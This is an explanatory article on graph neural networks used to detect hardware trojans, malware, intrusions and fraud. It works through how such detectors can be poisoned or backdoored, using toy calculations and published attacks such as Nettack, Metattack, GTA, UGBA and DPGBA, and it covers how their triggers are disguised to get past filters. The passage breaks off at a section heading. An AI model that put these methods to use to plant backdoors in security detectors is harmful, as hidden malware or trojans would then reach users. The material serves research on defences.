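# Graph neural networks in security: detecting hardware trojans, malware, intrusions and fraud, and the risk of poisoned training data

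## What is a graph neural network, and what does it mean to poison one?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them. Most other neural networks take a grid of pixels, a sequence of words or a row of a table, none of which represents circuits, programs, computer networks or payment systems well. The signs that one of these is malicious are also often in how its parts connect. Security researchers have therefore trained GNNs to search chip designs for hidden malicious circuits, programs for malware, records of system activity for intrusions, and account networks for fraud.

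Attackers benefit when these detectors make particular mistakes, and some attackers can influence the training data. Malware authors release files that later end up in training sets, and fraudsters open accounts and make payments that banks later train on. Poisoning means changing training examples, their labels or both so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. How much an attacker can achieve this way depends on how a GNN turns a graph into a prediction.

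### Turning things into graphs

*TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses a full adder, the small circuit that adds two bits and a carry from the previous column, to show how a design written in a hardware description language becomes a graph. The nodes are signals, constants and operations such as "xor". A directed link runs from node *i* to node *j* if the value of *i* depends on *j*, or if the operation *j* acts on *i*. The links therefore run from outputs back to inputs, so the sum points to an xor operation, which points to the input bits. Real designs are much bigger. One version of the AES encryption circuit in the paper's dataset has 20,446 nodes and 25,036 links.

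Later in the design process, the circuit becomes a netlist, which describes it as logic gates and the wires between them. *NetDeTox* (2025) represents each gate as a node and each wire as a link. The full adder's graph then shrinks to five nodes (two XOR gates, two AND gates and one OR gate) and four links.

A program can be represented by at least two kinds of graph, both defined in the survey *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025). In a control flow graph, the nodes are blocks of instructions, and each block links to the blocks that can run next. In a function call graph, the nodes are functions, and each function links to the functions it calls. Suppose a program asks for a password and then either opens a file or prints an error. Its control flow graph has a block that checks the password, with a link to each outcome. Its function call graph has a main function with links to the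 functions that read input, check the password, open the file and print the error.

The usual graph of a computer's activity is a provenance graph, which links processes, files and network connections by the operations between them. Suppose a mail program saves an attachment, a word processor opens it and starts a command shell, and the shell connects to an unknown address. The graph has five nodes (three processes, a file and a connection) and four links. Saving an attachment or opening a connection is ordinary on its own, but an analyst would notice the whole chain. A detector can also combine graphs of code and behaviour. *Learning Joint Embeddings of Function and Process Call Graphs for Malware Detection* (2025) pairs a program's function call graph with a graph of how its processes interact. Its GNN did better with the two as separate graphs than with either alone or with both merged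 into one.

In a payment network, accounts are nodes and transfers are links. If three accounts, each a week old, each send 900 euros to a fourth that is emptied the same evening, the three payments form a graph with four nodes and three links pointing to the fourth account. A bank could also add phones and cards as nodes, so that two accounts registered to the same phone would be two links apart.

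Each node also has features, such as the type of a gate, the number of instructions in a function, or the age of an account. The detector's designer chooses the nodes, links and features, and this choice determines what information the model receives and what an attacker can usefully change.

### Message passing

A GNN works in rounds. In each round every node gathers the current descriptions of its neighbours, condenses them into one, and uses the result to update its own description. This is message passing. The condensing step is usually a sum, an average or a maximum, because the neighbours of a node come in no particular order. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave the scheme a general form, into which at least eight earlier models fit:

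$$h_v^{t+1} = U_t\Big(h_v^t,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_t(h_v^t, h_u^t, e_{uv})\Big)$$

Here $h_v^t$ is the description of node $v$ after $t$ rounds, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ holds the features of the link between $v$ and its neighbour $u$, such as the amount of a transfer. Training adjusts two functions, $M_t$, which computes the message from one neighbour, and $U_t$, which computes the node's new description from its old one and the sum of the messages from all its neighbours.

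The best-known special case is the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One round, or layer, is:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

- $H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row per node, holding the descriptions after $l$ rounds. $H^{(0)}$ is $X$, the raw features.
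- $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. $\tilde{A} = A + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, adds a link from every node to itself, so that its own description counts too.
- $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix that holds, for each node, its number of links including the one to itself. The two factors $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ divide what passes between two nodes by the square root of the product of their counts, which keeps heavily connected nodes from swamping the rest.
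- $W^{(l)}$ is the matrix of weights that training adjusts.
- $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function applied to every entry, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

$A$ and $X$ describe the input graph, and training sets only the weights $W$. The network applies the same $W$ to every node in every graph, so an error it learns from poisoned examples carries over to graphs the attacker has never touched.

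A path of three nodes, A–B–C, illustrates the rest. A starts with the value 1, and B and C start with 0. The example leaves out $W$ and $\sigma$, and each node takes the plain average of itself and its neighbours, which is how Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) write the averaging step in *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security*.

| Node | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
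|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.417 |
| B | 0 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

(With Kipf and Welling's square roots B would have 0.408 and then 0.340, while A and C stay as they are.)

After two rounds, C has a value above zero, although it has no direct link to A and its own feature never changed. Whoever controls A can therefore influence the verdict on C. If A starts at 0, C ends at 0. An attacker can also influence C by changing links. If the link between B and C is removed, C stays at 0 however many rounds are run. Adding a direct link between A and C raises C to 0.333 in one round.

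The attacker can also add a node. Suppose the value 1 means "known to be malicious" and the detector raises an alarm at 0.15. C has a value of 0.167, so it triggers the alarm. If the attacker attaches a harmless fourth node with the value 0 to C, C's value after two rounds is 0.111, which is too low to trigger it. A trained network also applies weights, which make the effect harder for an attacker to predict, but the added node can still affect nodes the same number of steps away. Kipf and Welling note that with $k$ layers, a node's result depends on everything up to $k$ steps away, and they use two layers in most of their experiments.

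Other GNNs differ mainly in how they combine neighbours, which affects whether this kind of dilution works. The graph isomorphism network adds the neighbours' values together. In the example, the fourth node has the value 0, so it would not change the sum and the attack would fail, though a node with a negative value would lower the sum. The graph attention network learns how much weight to give each neighbour, which could reduce the influence of a misleading one, or increase it if the attacker has influenced the training.

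The links that create this exposure can also make a network much more accurate. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compared graph convolutional networks with ordinary networks that ignore links. With two layers, accuracy was 56% without the links and 80% with them. This gain explains the appeal of GNNs, but it is also a rough measure of how much their classifications can depend on connections that somebody else may control.

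### From node descriptions to a verdict

After the last round, a classifier uses the descriptions to answer one of three kinds of question. In node classification, it judges each node by its final description, such as whether an account is fraudulent or a gate belongs to a trojan. In link classification, it uses the descriptions of both ends and the link's own features to judge the link, such as whether a login is legitimate. In link prediction, it judges whether a link between two nodes is likely to exist at all. Alrahis and colleagues describe a common method for link prediction, extracting the small graph within a few steps of the two nodes and classifying it.

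Graph classification assigns one label to a whole program or chip design. *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis* (2023) discusses one chip detector that labels the entire design and another that works on individual gates and can therefore show where the trojan is.

To classify a whole graph, the network must combine thousands of node descriptions into one. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does this in two steps. The first step, pooling, uses a separate trainable layer to score every node and keeps only a fixed fraction of them, for instance the top-scoring 60%. The second step, readout, takes the sum, mean or maximum of each feature over the remaining nodes. The resulting vector goes into a small ordinary neural network that outputs two probabilities, one for infected and one for clean.

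In the A–B–C example, a readout over all three nodes gives a sum of 0.861, a mean of 0.287 and a maximum of 0.417. Adding three unconnected nodes with the value 0 halves the mean to 0.144 but leaves the sum and maximum unchanged. A mean dilutes the signal from a few dozen malicious gates among 20,000 in the same way. Pooling can help if its scoring layer, which learns from the same training data as the rest of the network, has learned to keep the right nodes.

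### What the model learns from

In supervised learning, every training example has a label, such as "infected" or "clean". Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows when the model gives an example's label a low probability. Anyone who can change labels or add examples can therefore change which weights produce a low loss.

GNNs often need few labels. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled documents per class, which comes to 60 labels for Pubmed, a network of 19,717 scientific papers in three classes. The computation also used the features and citations of all the other papers. This is semi-supervised learning, and it means an attacker can try to poison the training data without access to the labels. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report attacks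 on semi-supervised methods other than GNNs in which altering a small fraction of the unlabelled data changed the predictions on chosen targets.

Anomaly-based detection needs no labelled attacks. The model trains on a record of ordinary operation and gives a high score to whatever departs from it. In principle it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but a new software update can look as strange as a break-in. The method also assumes that the record contains no attack, which is a fragile assumption when a detector keeps retraining on live data. Vassilev and colleagues cite detectors for industrial control systems, again not specifically GNNs, whose operators retrain them to follow gradual changes in the plant. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later lets the real attack through.

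### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

The clearest way to tell the attacks apart is by when the attacker acts and what he can touch.

| Attack | When | What the attacker changes | Effect on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After training | The input he wants misjudged | None, since the model is unaltered |
| Poisoning to degrade the model | Before or during training | Training examples, labels or both | Errors rise across the board |
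| Targeted poisoning | Before or during training | Training examples, labels or both | Little, apart from the chosen targets |
| Backdoor | During training and again at use | Training examples, then a trigger in the input | Little, as long as the trigger is absent |

In the example above, attaching a harmless node to C was evasion because the attacker changed the model's input without changing the model. It would have been poisoning if the attacker had altered training examples in the same way, causing the network to learn the wrong weights.

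A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model learns to associate a pattern, the trigger, with an answer of the attacker's choosing. It asks the most of the attacker. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and later inputs. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, break the procedure for GNNs into three steps. The attacker selects a share $\gamma$ of the training set, inserts the trigger $\Delta$ into those examples and changes their labels to the target class $y_t$. Somebody then trains the network on the mixture, often the unsuspecting owner. From then on

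$$\mathrm{GNN}(x + \Delta) = y_t, \qquad \mathrm{GNN}(x) = y$$

where $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label. The share $\gamma$ is the poisoning rate: at 5%, an attacker alters 50 graphs out of 1,000. In an image the trigger might be a small patch in a corner. In a graph it is usually a small subgraph or a set of feature values, and "$x + \Delta$" means wiring it in. When the network classifies nodes, one such subgraph can affect every node within as many steps as the network has layers.

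Labels are often the hardest part of the training data for an attacker to change. Malware authors can submit files to the platforms that supply training sets, but antivirus engines and other outside methods assign the labels. Clean-label attacks, which leave the labels unchanged, are therefore more realistic, but they typically need more poisoned examples.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model, a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. White-box results are useful as a worst case but are a poor guide to what a typical criminal could do. Some attackers control the model as well as the data, since owners may outsource the training of a GNN or download a ready-made one, and whoever supplies it can plant the backdoor directly.

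"Trojan" and "trigger" are terms used for both circuits and machine-learning models. A hardware trojan is a malicious modification of a circuit, and its trigger is the part that starts the damage when some rare condition occurs. Vassilev and colleagues also list "trojan" as a term for tampering with a machine-learning model. An attack can involve both kinds if someone plants a backdoor in the detector to protect a trojan in a chip. The attack then has two triggers, a circuit that sets off the trojan and a pattern that makes the detector classify the chip as clean.

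### Measuring detectors and attacks

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 programs, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 95 of the malicious programs and misses 5, which are false negatives. It also flags 9 harmless programs, which are false positives. Its accuracy is 98.6%. Its recall, the share of malicious programs it catches, is 95%, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 91.3%.

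Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that the attacker has not altered. The original and the poisoned model each have a clean accuracy, so each figure needs to be labelled with its model. If the original scores 98.6% and the poisoned model 98.4%, an owner who checks only clean accuracy will not notice the poisoning.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. If the attacker puts the trigger into 100 malicious programs and the model classifies 90 of them as harmless, the rate is 90%. But if the original model already missed five of those 90, the attack may have caused only 85 of the errors. This matters more when the original model is weaker. A careful evaluation either reports the original model's errors on the same inputs or counts only the inputs it classified correctly.

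Accuracy alone is a poor guide when attacks are rare. If ten of a million events are hostile, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate. One that catches all ten but flags 1% of the harmless events produces about 10,000 false alarms. Vassilev and colleagues therefore stress that security applications need very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms.

Such rates are hard to establish with small test sets. Thorat and colleagues report a precision of 98.66% and a recall of 92.30% for their trojan detector, and describe a test set of nine infected designs and two clean ones. Finding eight of the nine infected designs gives a recall of 88.9%, and finding all nine gives 100%, so the reported 92.30% must be an average over runs or be based on some other count. With two clean designs, the false-positive rate in any one run can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

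## How can training data be corrupted without spoiling the model's ordinary accuracy?

A backdoor can leave a detector's clean accuracy exactly where it was. This is easiest to see in a detector with only two inputs. One is whether a graph contains a suspicious motif, a small pattern of nodes and links typical of infected graphs. The other is whether it contains the attacker's trigger. Each counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. After training on poisoned data, the detector computes

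$$\text{score} = 4 \times \text{motif} - 5 \times \text{trigger} - 2$$

and flags the graph if the score is positive.

| Graph | Motif | Trigger | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | −2 | No |
| Infected | 1 | 0 | +2 | Yes |
| Infected, with the trigger | 1 | 1 | −3 | No |

Suppose the training set holds 1,000 graphs, 500 of them infected. The attacker takes 50 of the infected graphs, adds the trigger and changes their labels to "clean". If the trigger's weight starts at 0, each of these graphs scores +2, which contradicts its new label and produces a large loss. Training could reduce that loss by shrinking the 4 or lowering the −2, but either change would also lower the scores of the other 450 infected graphs, which are still labeled "infected". A negative weight on the trigger affects only the 50 altered graphs, because no other graph contains it, so nearly all of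 the correction goes into that weight. Any trigger weight below −2 makes the model classify these graphs as clean, and −5 does so by a wide margin.

In an unaltered graph the trigger is absent, so the −5 drops out and the poisoned model computes the same score as the original. Testing on unaltered graphs therefore can't reveal the backdoor, however many are used. In real GNNs, the weights that respond to the trigger also process everything else, so the backdoor can affect scores on unaltered graphs too. In most of the experiments below, it lowers accuracy by at most three points.

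The changed labels account for most of the attack's effect. Suppose the attacker instead adds the trigger to 50 clean graphs and leaves their correct labels alone. These graphs already score −2, so training has little to correct. With the usual logistic loss, a relabelled infected graph initially pushes the trigger's weight down about 7.4 times as strongly as each of these graphs does. This helps to explain why clean-label attacks need more poisoned examples. *DMGNN* (2024) mentions a clean-label attack against graph classification with GNNs, and Yang and colleagues list a later one against node classification.

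### The attacker's problem has two levels

In the toy example it was obvious how training would respond to the poisoned graphs. With a real network the attacker has to work this out, and Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, write his task as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat{G})\big)$$

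Here $G$ is the original graph, $\hat{G}$ is the altered one, and $\Phi(G)$ is the set of alterations open to the attacker. The network $f$ has weights $\theta$. In the right-hand part, the defender trains as usual, finding the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise his loss on whatever data he has. In the left-hand part, the attacker picks the alteration that will minimise his own loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$, once the defender has finished training.

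Evasion is a single-level optimization problem because the model stays fixed while the attacker tries different inputs. In poisoning, each candidate change to the training data produces a different model, so checking it exactly would take a new training run. There are also far too many candidates to check. Cora, a standard benchmark network of 2,708 scientific papers, has about 3.7 million pairs of papers that an attacker could link or unlink, and more than $10^{30}$ ways to change five of them. Attackers therefore use approximations. They also rarely know the defender's model, so they train their own as a surrogate and rely on the attack carrying over.

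The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ determines what kind of attack this is. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy sets it to the negative of the classification loss, so that every error helps him. If he cares about one account or one program, he counts only the loss on that target. For a backdoor, he counts the loss on inputs that carry the trigger, measured against the class he wants. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, give the backdoor version for node classification, here in slightly simplified notation:

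$$\min_{V_P,\,\theta_g} \sum_{v \in V_U} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(v \oplus g_v),\, y_t\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(v),\, y_v\big) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(v \oplus g_v),\, y_t\big)$$

- $V_L$ is the set of ordinary labelled nodes, and $y_v$ is the correct label of node $v$.
- $V_P$ is the set of nodes the attacker poisons, and $y_t$ is the class he wants.
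- $v \oplus g_v$ is node $v$ with the trigger $g_v$ attached, and $\theta_g$ holds the weights of a small network that generates the triggers.
- $V_U$ is a set of unlabelled nodes on which the attacker rehearses.
- $\ell$ is the loss on a single node.

The first of the two sums in the defender's training loss is the loss on ordinary nodes with correct labels, which the defender would have minimised anyway. Minimising it preserves clean accuracy, so the attacker does not have to.

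### Nettack and Metattack

The first poisoning attacks on GNNs, such as Nettack (Zügner and colleagues, 2018), did not use triggers. Nettack targets a single node, adding and removing links and changing node features until a surrogate model misclassifies it. The surrogate stays fixed during the search, which avoids the two-level problem of retraining the model for every candidate change. Zügner and colleagues then tested the attack by training a new classifier on the altered graph.

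Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 attack, usually called Metattack, tackles the two-level problem directly and targets the whole network. It treats the graph's links as a setting of the training procedure and estimates how changing each link would affect the attacker's loss after training. It then makes the most damaging change and repeats the process until it reaches its limit on changes. The attack changes no labels and must not leave any node without links. It can only slightly alter how many nodes have few or many links, because an obvious shift might alert the owner.

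A graph convolutional network trained on the altered graph sometimes did worse than a simple model that ignored the links. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that changing 5% of the links in Citeseer, another citation network, raised the error rate to over 30%. The comparison with the simple model is more informative, because GNNs make many mistakes on citation networks even without an attack. In later experiments on Cora, their error rate without an attack was around 16%.

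Malware authors and fraudsters usually gain little by reducing a detector's overall accuracy, because an owner with some trustworthy test data would notice the loss and might never deploy the model. For this reason, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) argue in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* that a backdoor should not affect accuracy on clean graphs.

### Backdoors with a random subgraph

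Zhang and colleagues attacked graph classification using a random subgraph as the trigger. To insert it, they randomly picked as many nodes in a graph as the trigger contains and replaced the links among them with the trigger's links. By default, the trigger has a fifth as many nodes as the average graph and links about 80% of the possible pairs. They inserted it into 5% of the training graphs and changed those graphs' labels to the target class. The attacker does not need to know the defender's neural network.

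The experiments tested the attack on a graph isomorphism network, using three datasets. The Bitcoin dataset has 658 graphs, each showing a transaction and the transactions it exchanges money with, and the task is to spot illicit ones. The Twitter dataset has 1,481 graphs of users and their contacts, and the task is to spot fake users. COLLAB has 5,000 graphs of scientific collaborations, which the network sorts by field of physics. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker altered roughly 22 training graphs for Bitcoin and 49 for Twitter.

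This table shows how often the network assigned the attacker's class to graphs that belonged to another:

| Where the trigger was | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Both | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The attack success rate in the bottom row overstates the backdoor's effect. The original Bitcoin detector already missed 40% of illicit transactions, and inserting the trigger into test graphs also caused errors in the original models, particularly on COLLAB. Beyond these baseline errors, the backdoor added 27 percentage points on Bitcoin, 58 on Twitter and 23 on COLLAB. Twitter is the only dataset where the network mostly worked before the attack and mostly failed on triggered graphs afterwards.

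Clean accuracy fell from 73% to 70% on Bitcoin, from 71% to 69% on Twitter and from 78% to 75% on COLLAB. The model's owner could easily overlook drops this small, because the owner has no unpoisoned model to compare with and the measurements are imprecise. With the 220 graphs in the Bitcoin test set, a measured accuracy of 73% has a standard error of about three points.

The attack worked less well when the trigger resembled the rest of the data, so attackers had to balance making a trigger easy for the network to learn against making it hard for a defender to notice. Purely random subgraphs succeeded more often than ones built to imitate natural networks, and success dipped when a trigger had the same density of links as the graphs around it. On Twitter, a new random subgraph for every graph worked almost as well as a fixed one (81% against 82%), perhaps because subgraphs of the same size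 and density are similar enough for the network to treat them as one pattern.

### Triggers that adapt to their surroundings

*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed trigger with a neural network that designs a trigger for each graph. The attack, GTA, substitutes the trigger for a part of the graph that already resembles it, so few links change. The attacker has more power than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. He supplies a tampered pre-trained GNN, which the victim then adapts to the victim's own task, so this is not an attack through data alone. The attacker also needs some data from that task, but usually not much.

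Xi and colleagues tampered with a graph neural network trained on one collection of molecules, then adapted it to another. With 1% of the second collection, the GTA attack had a success rate of 98.0%, and the poisoned model's clean accuracy was 1.4 points below the original's. A simpler attack that used the same fully connected trigger for every graph reached 89.4%. The gap was wider on a graph of 5,664 Bitcoin transactions, where the goal was to change the classification of every unlabelled node within reach of the trigger. GTA succeeded on 89.7% of these nodes and the fixed trigger on 52.1%.

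Dai and colleagues found that these attacks needed many poisoned nodes to work well on large networks. On OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, GTA succeeded 37.4% of the time with 80 poisoned nodes and 94.8% with 2,400, while random subgraphs almost never succeeded with 80. The triggers were also easy to remove. Linked nodes in most networks tend to be similar, a property called homophily, but the triggers were unlike the nodes they were attached to. When Dai and colleagues deleted the 10% of links that joined the least similar nodes, GTA's success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.4%.

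Their own attack, UGBA, addresses both problems. It groups the nodes by the descriptions a GNN computes for them, then poisons representative nodes from each group to avoid using its budget on near-duplicates. Its generator produces triggers of at most three nodes whose features resemble those of the target. On Cora, with ten poisoned nodes, the attack success rate was 96.95%. Clean accuracy was 83.90% for the poisoned model and 83.09% for the original, a difference that is probably noise. The attack used a graph convolutional network as its surrogate, but these figures are averages over three kinds of GNN, so the backdoor also worked on networks it had not been trained against.

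The share of all nodes poisoned understates how much of the training data the attacker had to corrupt. Ten nodes out of 2,708 is 0.4%, but the network learned from labels on only about a tenth of the nodes, so the attacker's ten made up around 4% of those labels. On OGB-arxiv, 160 poisoned nodes were 0.1% of all nodes and about 1% of the labels. The attacker also had access to the training data, could assign any labels to the poisoned nodes and could attach triggers both before and after training.

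UGBA's disguise was flawed because it measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of features and ignores their size. A node with the features (1, 2) therefore counts as perfectly similar to one with (100, 200). Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that this had let UGBA's generator produce triggers with very large feature values, which are easy for a network to learn but equally easy to spot. They trained an outlier detector on the poisoned graph and removed the 3% of nodes that looked most unusual, which eliminated the triggers of both GTA and UGBA.

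The DPGBA attack trains its trigger generator against a second network, which is trained to tell trigger nodes from typical ordinary ones, until the triggers are hard to distinguish. On its own, this weakens the backdoor because the victim's network no longer has an obvious pattern to learn. DPGBA compensates by rewarding triggers that make the network's representations of poisoned nodes similar to one another and to those of the target class.

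The table gives attack success rates on Cora, with ten poisoned nodes and triggers of at most three nodes. The two middle columns come from Dai and colleagues' paper on UGBA, and the two on the right come from Zhang, Lin and colleagues' paper on DPGBA, so the unfiltered figures differ slightly.

| Attack | No filter | Dissimilar links removed | No filter | Outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
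| Random subgraph (better of two variants) | 42.5% | 19.6% | 45.3% | 44.1% |
| GTA | 90.3% | 17.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| UGBA | 97.0% | 98.9% | 95.1% | 0% |
| DPGBA | – | – | 96.7% | 93.9% |

DPGBA's clean accuracy was 83.6%, against 83.9% for the original model. The random subgraph got past the outlier filter because its features followed the averages of the real data, but it was never very effective. The results for UGBA and DPGBA show that an attack can get past a filter its designers anticipated. They are weaker evidence that it can get past other filters, as UGBA's collapse a year later illustrates.

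Later work has mostly made the attack harder to detect or extended it to other kinds of training. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, keep each altered feature within its normal range and type, so that a trigger contains no impossible values. They report success rates above 94% against a defence that classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. *HeteroHBA* (2025) applies the two-level method to graphs with several types of node, and favours triggers that connect in different ways. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) returns to a fixed set of triggers, condensed from real subgraphs, to make one attack work across different training methods. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*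 (2025) attacks networks pre-trained on many graphs for later use on other tasks. Its triggers have three nodes with identical features, which a generator fits to each target.

This disguise may have a limit. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) points out that a trigger node's neighbours include other trigger nodes as well as the target. A trigger node that closely resembles the target can still differ from the average of its neighbourhood, because the attacker has designed the trigger as a whole to change the verdict. The older attacks are still used to test defences. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) evaluates its defence against random subgraphs, GTA, UGBA and in-distribution triggers of the kind DPGBA introduced.

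### Triggers that a circuit or program can carry

In a social network, almost any small subgraph is possible. An attacker can open three accounts, have them follow one another in any pattern, and link them to a fourth. Dai and colleagues note that the attacker may also be able to supply false labels, since platforms label many malicious users based on other users' reports. These conditions suit UGBA, which attaches new nodes and leaves existing links in place.

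It suits Zhang and colleagues' attack less well. Their method replaces the links among randomly chosen nodes, which can mean deleting links between other people's accounts or, in the Bitcoin dataset, payments already recorded on a public ledger. Their experiments show that a GNN can learn such a trigger, but an attacker could insert it only among nodes they control.

Circuits and programs limit an attacker's changes more strictly, because their links determine their function. A random new link in a netlist might feed a third signal into a gate with two inputs, or make two gates drive the same wire to opposite values. Even if the result is a valid circuit, it will probably compute something different from the original. In a control flow graph, a new link adds a jump, and a wrong jump may crash the program. The attacker gains nothing from a trojan or malware that passes inspection but no longer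 works.

The attacker therefore needs a function-preserving change, one that alters the graph of a circuit or program but not what the circuit or program does. Sending a signal through two inverters in a row adds two gates to a netlist without changing the signal's value, although a tool that simplifies circuits may remove them. In a program, the attacker can add calls that have no effect. Any backdoor attack on a chip detector, such as PoisonedGNN (2023), needs triggers of this sort.

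Xi and colleagues tested how much the restriction hinders an attacker, using 211 malicious and benign Android apps. A graph convolutional network classified each app by its function call graph. GTA could add calls that did nothing, but could not remove existing ones. The altered apps still worked when the researchers rebuilt them, installed them on a device, and ran the affected parts to check for crashes and errors.

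With this restriction, the attack success rate was 94.3%, compared with 97.2% when GTA could change the links freely. When the attacker could also increase the counts of certain instructions, which the network used as node features, the rate was 96.2%, compared with 100% without restrictions. All four figures are consistent with a test on 106 apps, half of the collection. If Xi and colleagues tested that many, the restriction made the attack fail on only three or four more apps, too few to measure its effect precisely. The attacker again supplied a tampered model, so the experiment does not show that the attack would have worked with poisoned apps alone. Xi and colleagues also acknowledge that a defender who decompiles the apps might recognise the useless calls and remove them.

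An attacker has fewer options with other kinds of data. Xi and colleagues give the example of fingerprints, which a person cannot easily alter to produce a chosen graph. For molecules, it is hard even to check whether a compound with the altered structure could exist.

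## How do graph networks look for hardware trojans and copied chip designs?

A modern chip combines many blocks, such as processor cores, encryption units and memory controllers. Designing them all in-house is slow and expensive, so chip makers license many from outside vendors. The industry calls these blocks IP (intellectual property) cores. A vendor may deliver a block as code in a hardware description language, as a netlist or as a finished physical layout. Most chip companies also use another company's factory, though Alrahis and colleagues name Intel and Samsung as exceptions.

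Each time a chip design changes hands, someone has a chance to add a hardware trojan. Yasaei and colleagues consider three routes during design: an employee alters the code, an outside company's design tool inserts the trojan while processing the code, or a vendor hides the trojan in a circuit block it sells. A factory can add one later by altering the layout. Chip makers want to find trojans early because they usually can't patch a manufactured circuit as they can software.

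Most trojans have two parts, an activation circuit (the hardware trigger described earlier) and a payload that does the damage. Thorat and colleagues built an example into a small processor. Its activation circuit counts certain instructions. Once the count passes 100, the payload replaces incoming instructions with one that interrupts the processor's work. Other payloads leak encryption keys or waste power. Some trojans have no activation circuit and are always on.

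Ordinary testing rarely sets off a trojan. If a trojan activates only on one particular 32-bit value, a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of producing it. The simplest alternative is to compare the circuit with a trusted copy, known as a golden reference. This can reveal a trojan added at the factory, because the chip company can compare the chip with its own design, but it may have to destroy a chip to examine it. A company that buys a design block from an outside vendor has no trusted copy. The vendor wrote the code and often the specification, so both could include the trojan.

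Other methods only find what their users already know to look for. Formal verification can prove that a design never leaks its key, but that does not rule out a trojan that drains the battery. Searching a design for the graphs of known trojans misses new ones. Yasaei and colleagues also describe how attacks and defenses involving rarely used circuitry developed in response to each other. Defenders flagged circuits that stayed idle during testing, so other researchers designed trojans that were almost, but not completely, idle. A tool called FANCI then found these trojans by measuring how little influence they had on the output. A later attack, DeTrust, defeated FANCI by spreading the activation circuit over several stages.

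### From design code to a verdict

Yasaei, Yu and Al Faruque (2021), in *GNN4TJ*, trained a GNN to recognise infected designs without a trusted copy. GNN4TJ processes a design in six steps:

1. It merges the design's files into one and builds a data flow graph for each signal, showing what the signal's value depends on. It then joins these into a single graph of the kind described earlier for the full adder.
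2. It gives every node one of about 300 tags. There are 28 tags for operations, one for constants, and others for signal names that recur across designs, such as "clk" for a clock. Signals with unfamiliar names share a general tag.
3. Two graph convolution layers compute a description of 200 numbers for each node.
4. A scoring layer ranks the nodes and keeps the top 80%.
5. For each of the 200 numbers, the readout takes the maximum over the remaining nodes, which avoids the dilution that an average would cause.
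6. A small ordinary neural network turns the result into two probabilities, infected and clean, and the higher one is the verdict.

The tags don't record the values of constants, so a counter that waits for 3 looks the same as one that waits for 3 billion, although only the second would probably go unnoticed in testing. The vendor chooses the signal names and can change them without changing the circuit.

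Yasaei and colleagues extended the method to netlists in 2022. Signal names in netlists are mostly arbitrary, so they replaced the 300 tags with 17. Netlist graphs are also much larger. The graph of the AES encryption circuit averages about 13,000 nodes as design code and 300,000 as a netlist. They cut the netlist graph to about 100,000 nodes by removing those that only record how wires are grouped. The netlist version has three convolution layers and keeps 60% of the nodes.

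They also had to change a setting in the software that converts code into netlists, because by default the software deletes circuitry that affects no output. This would have removed some of the trojans, such as one that only wastes power.

### How well whole-design detectors work

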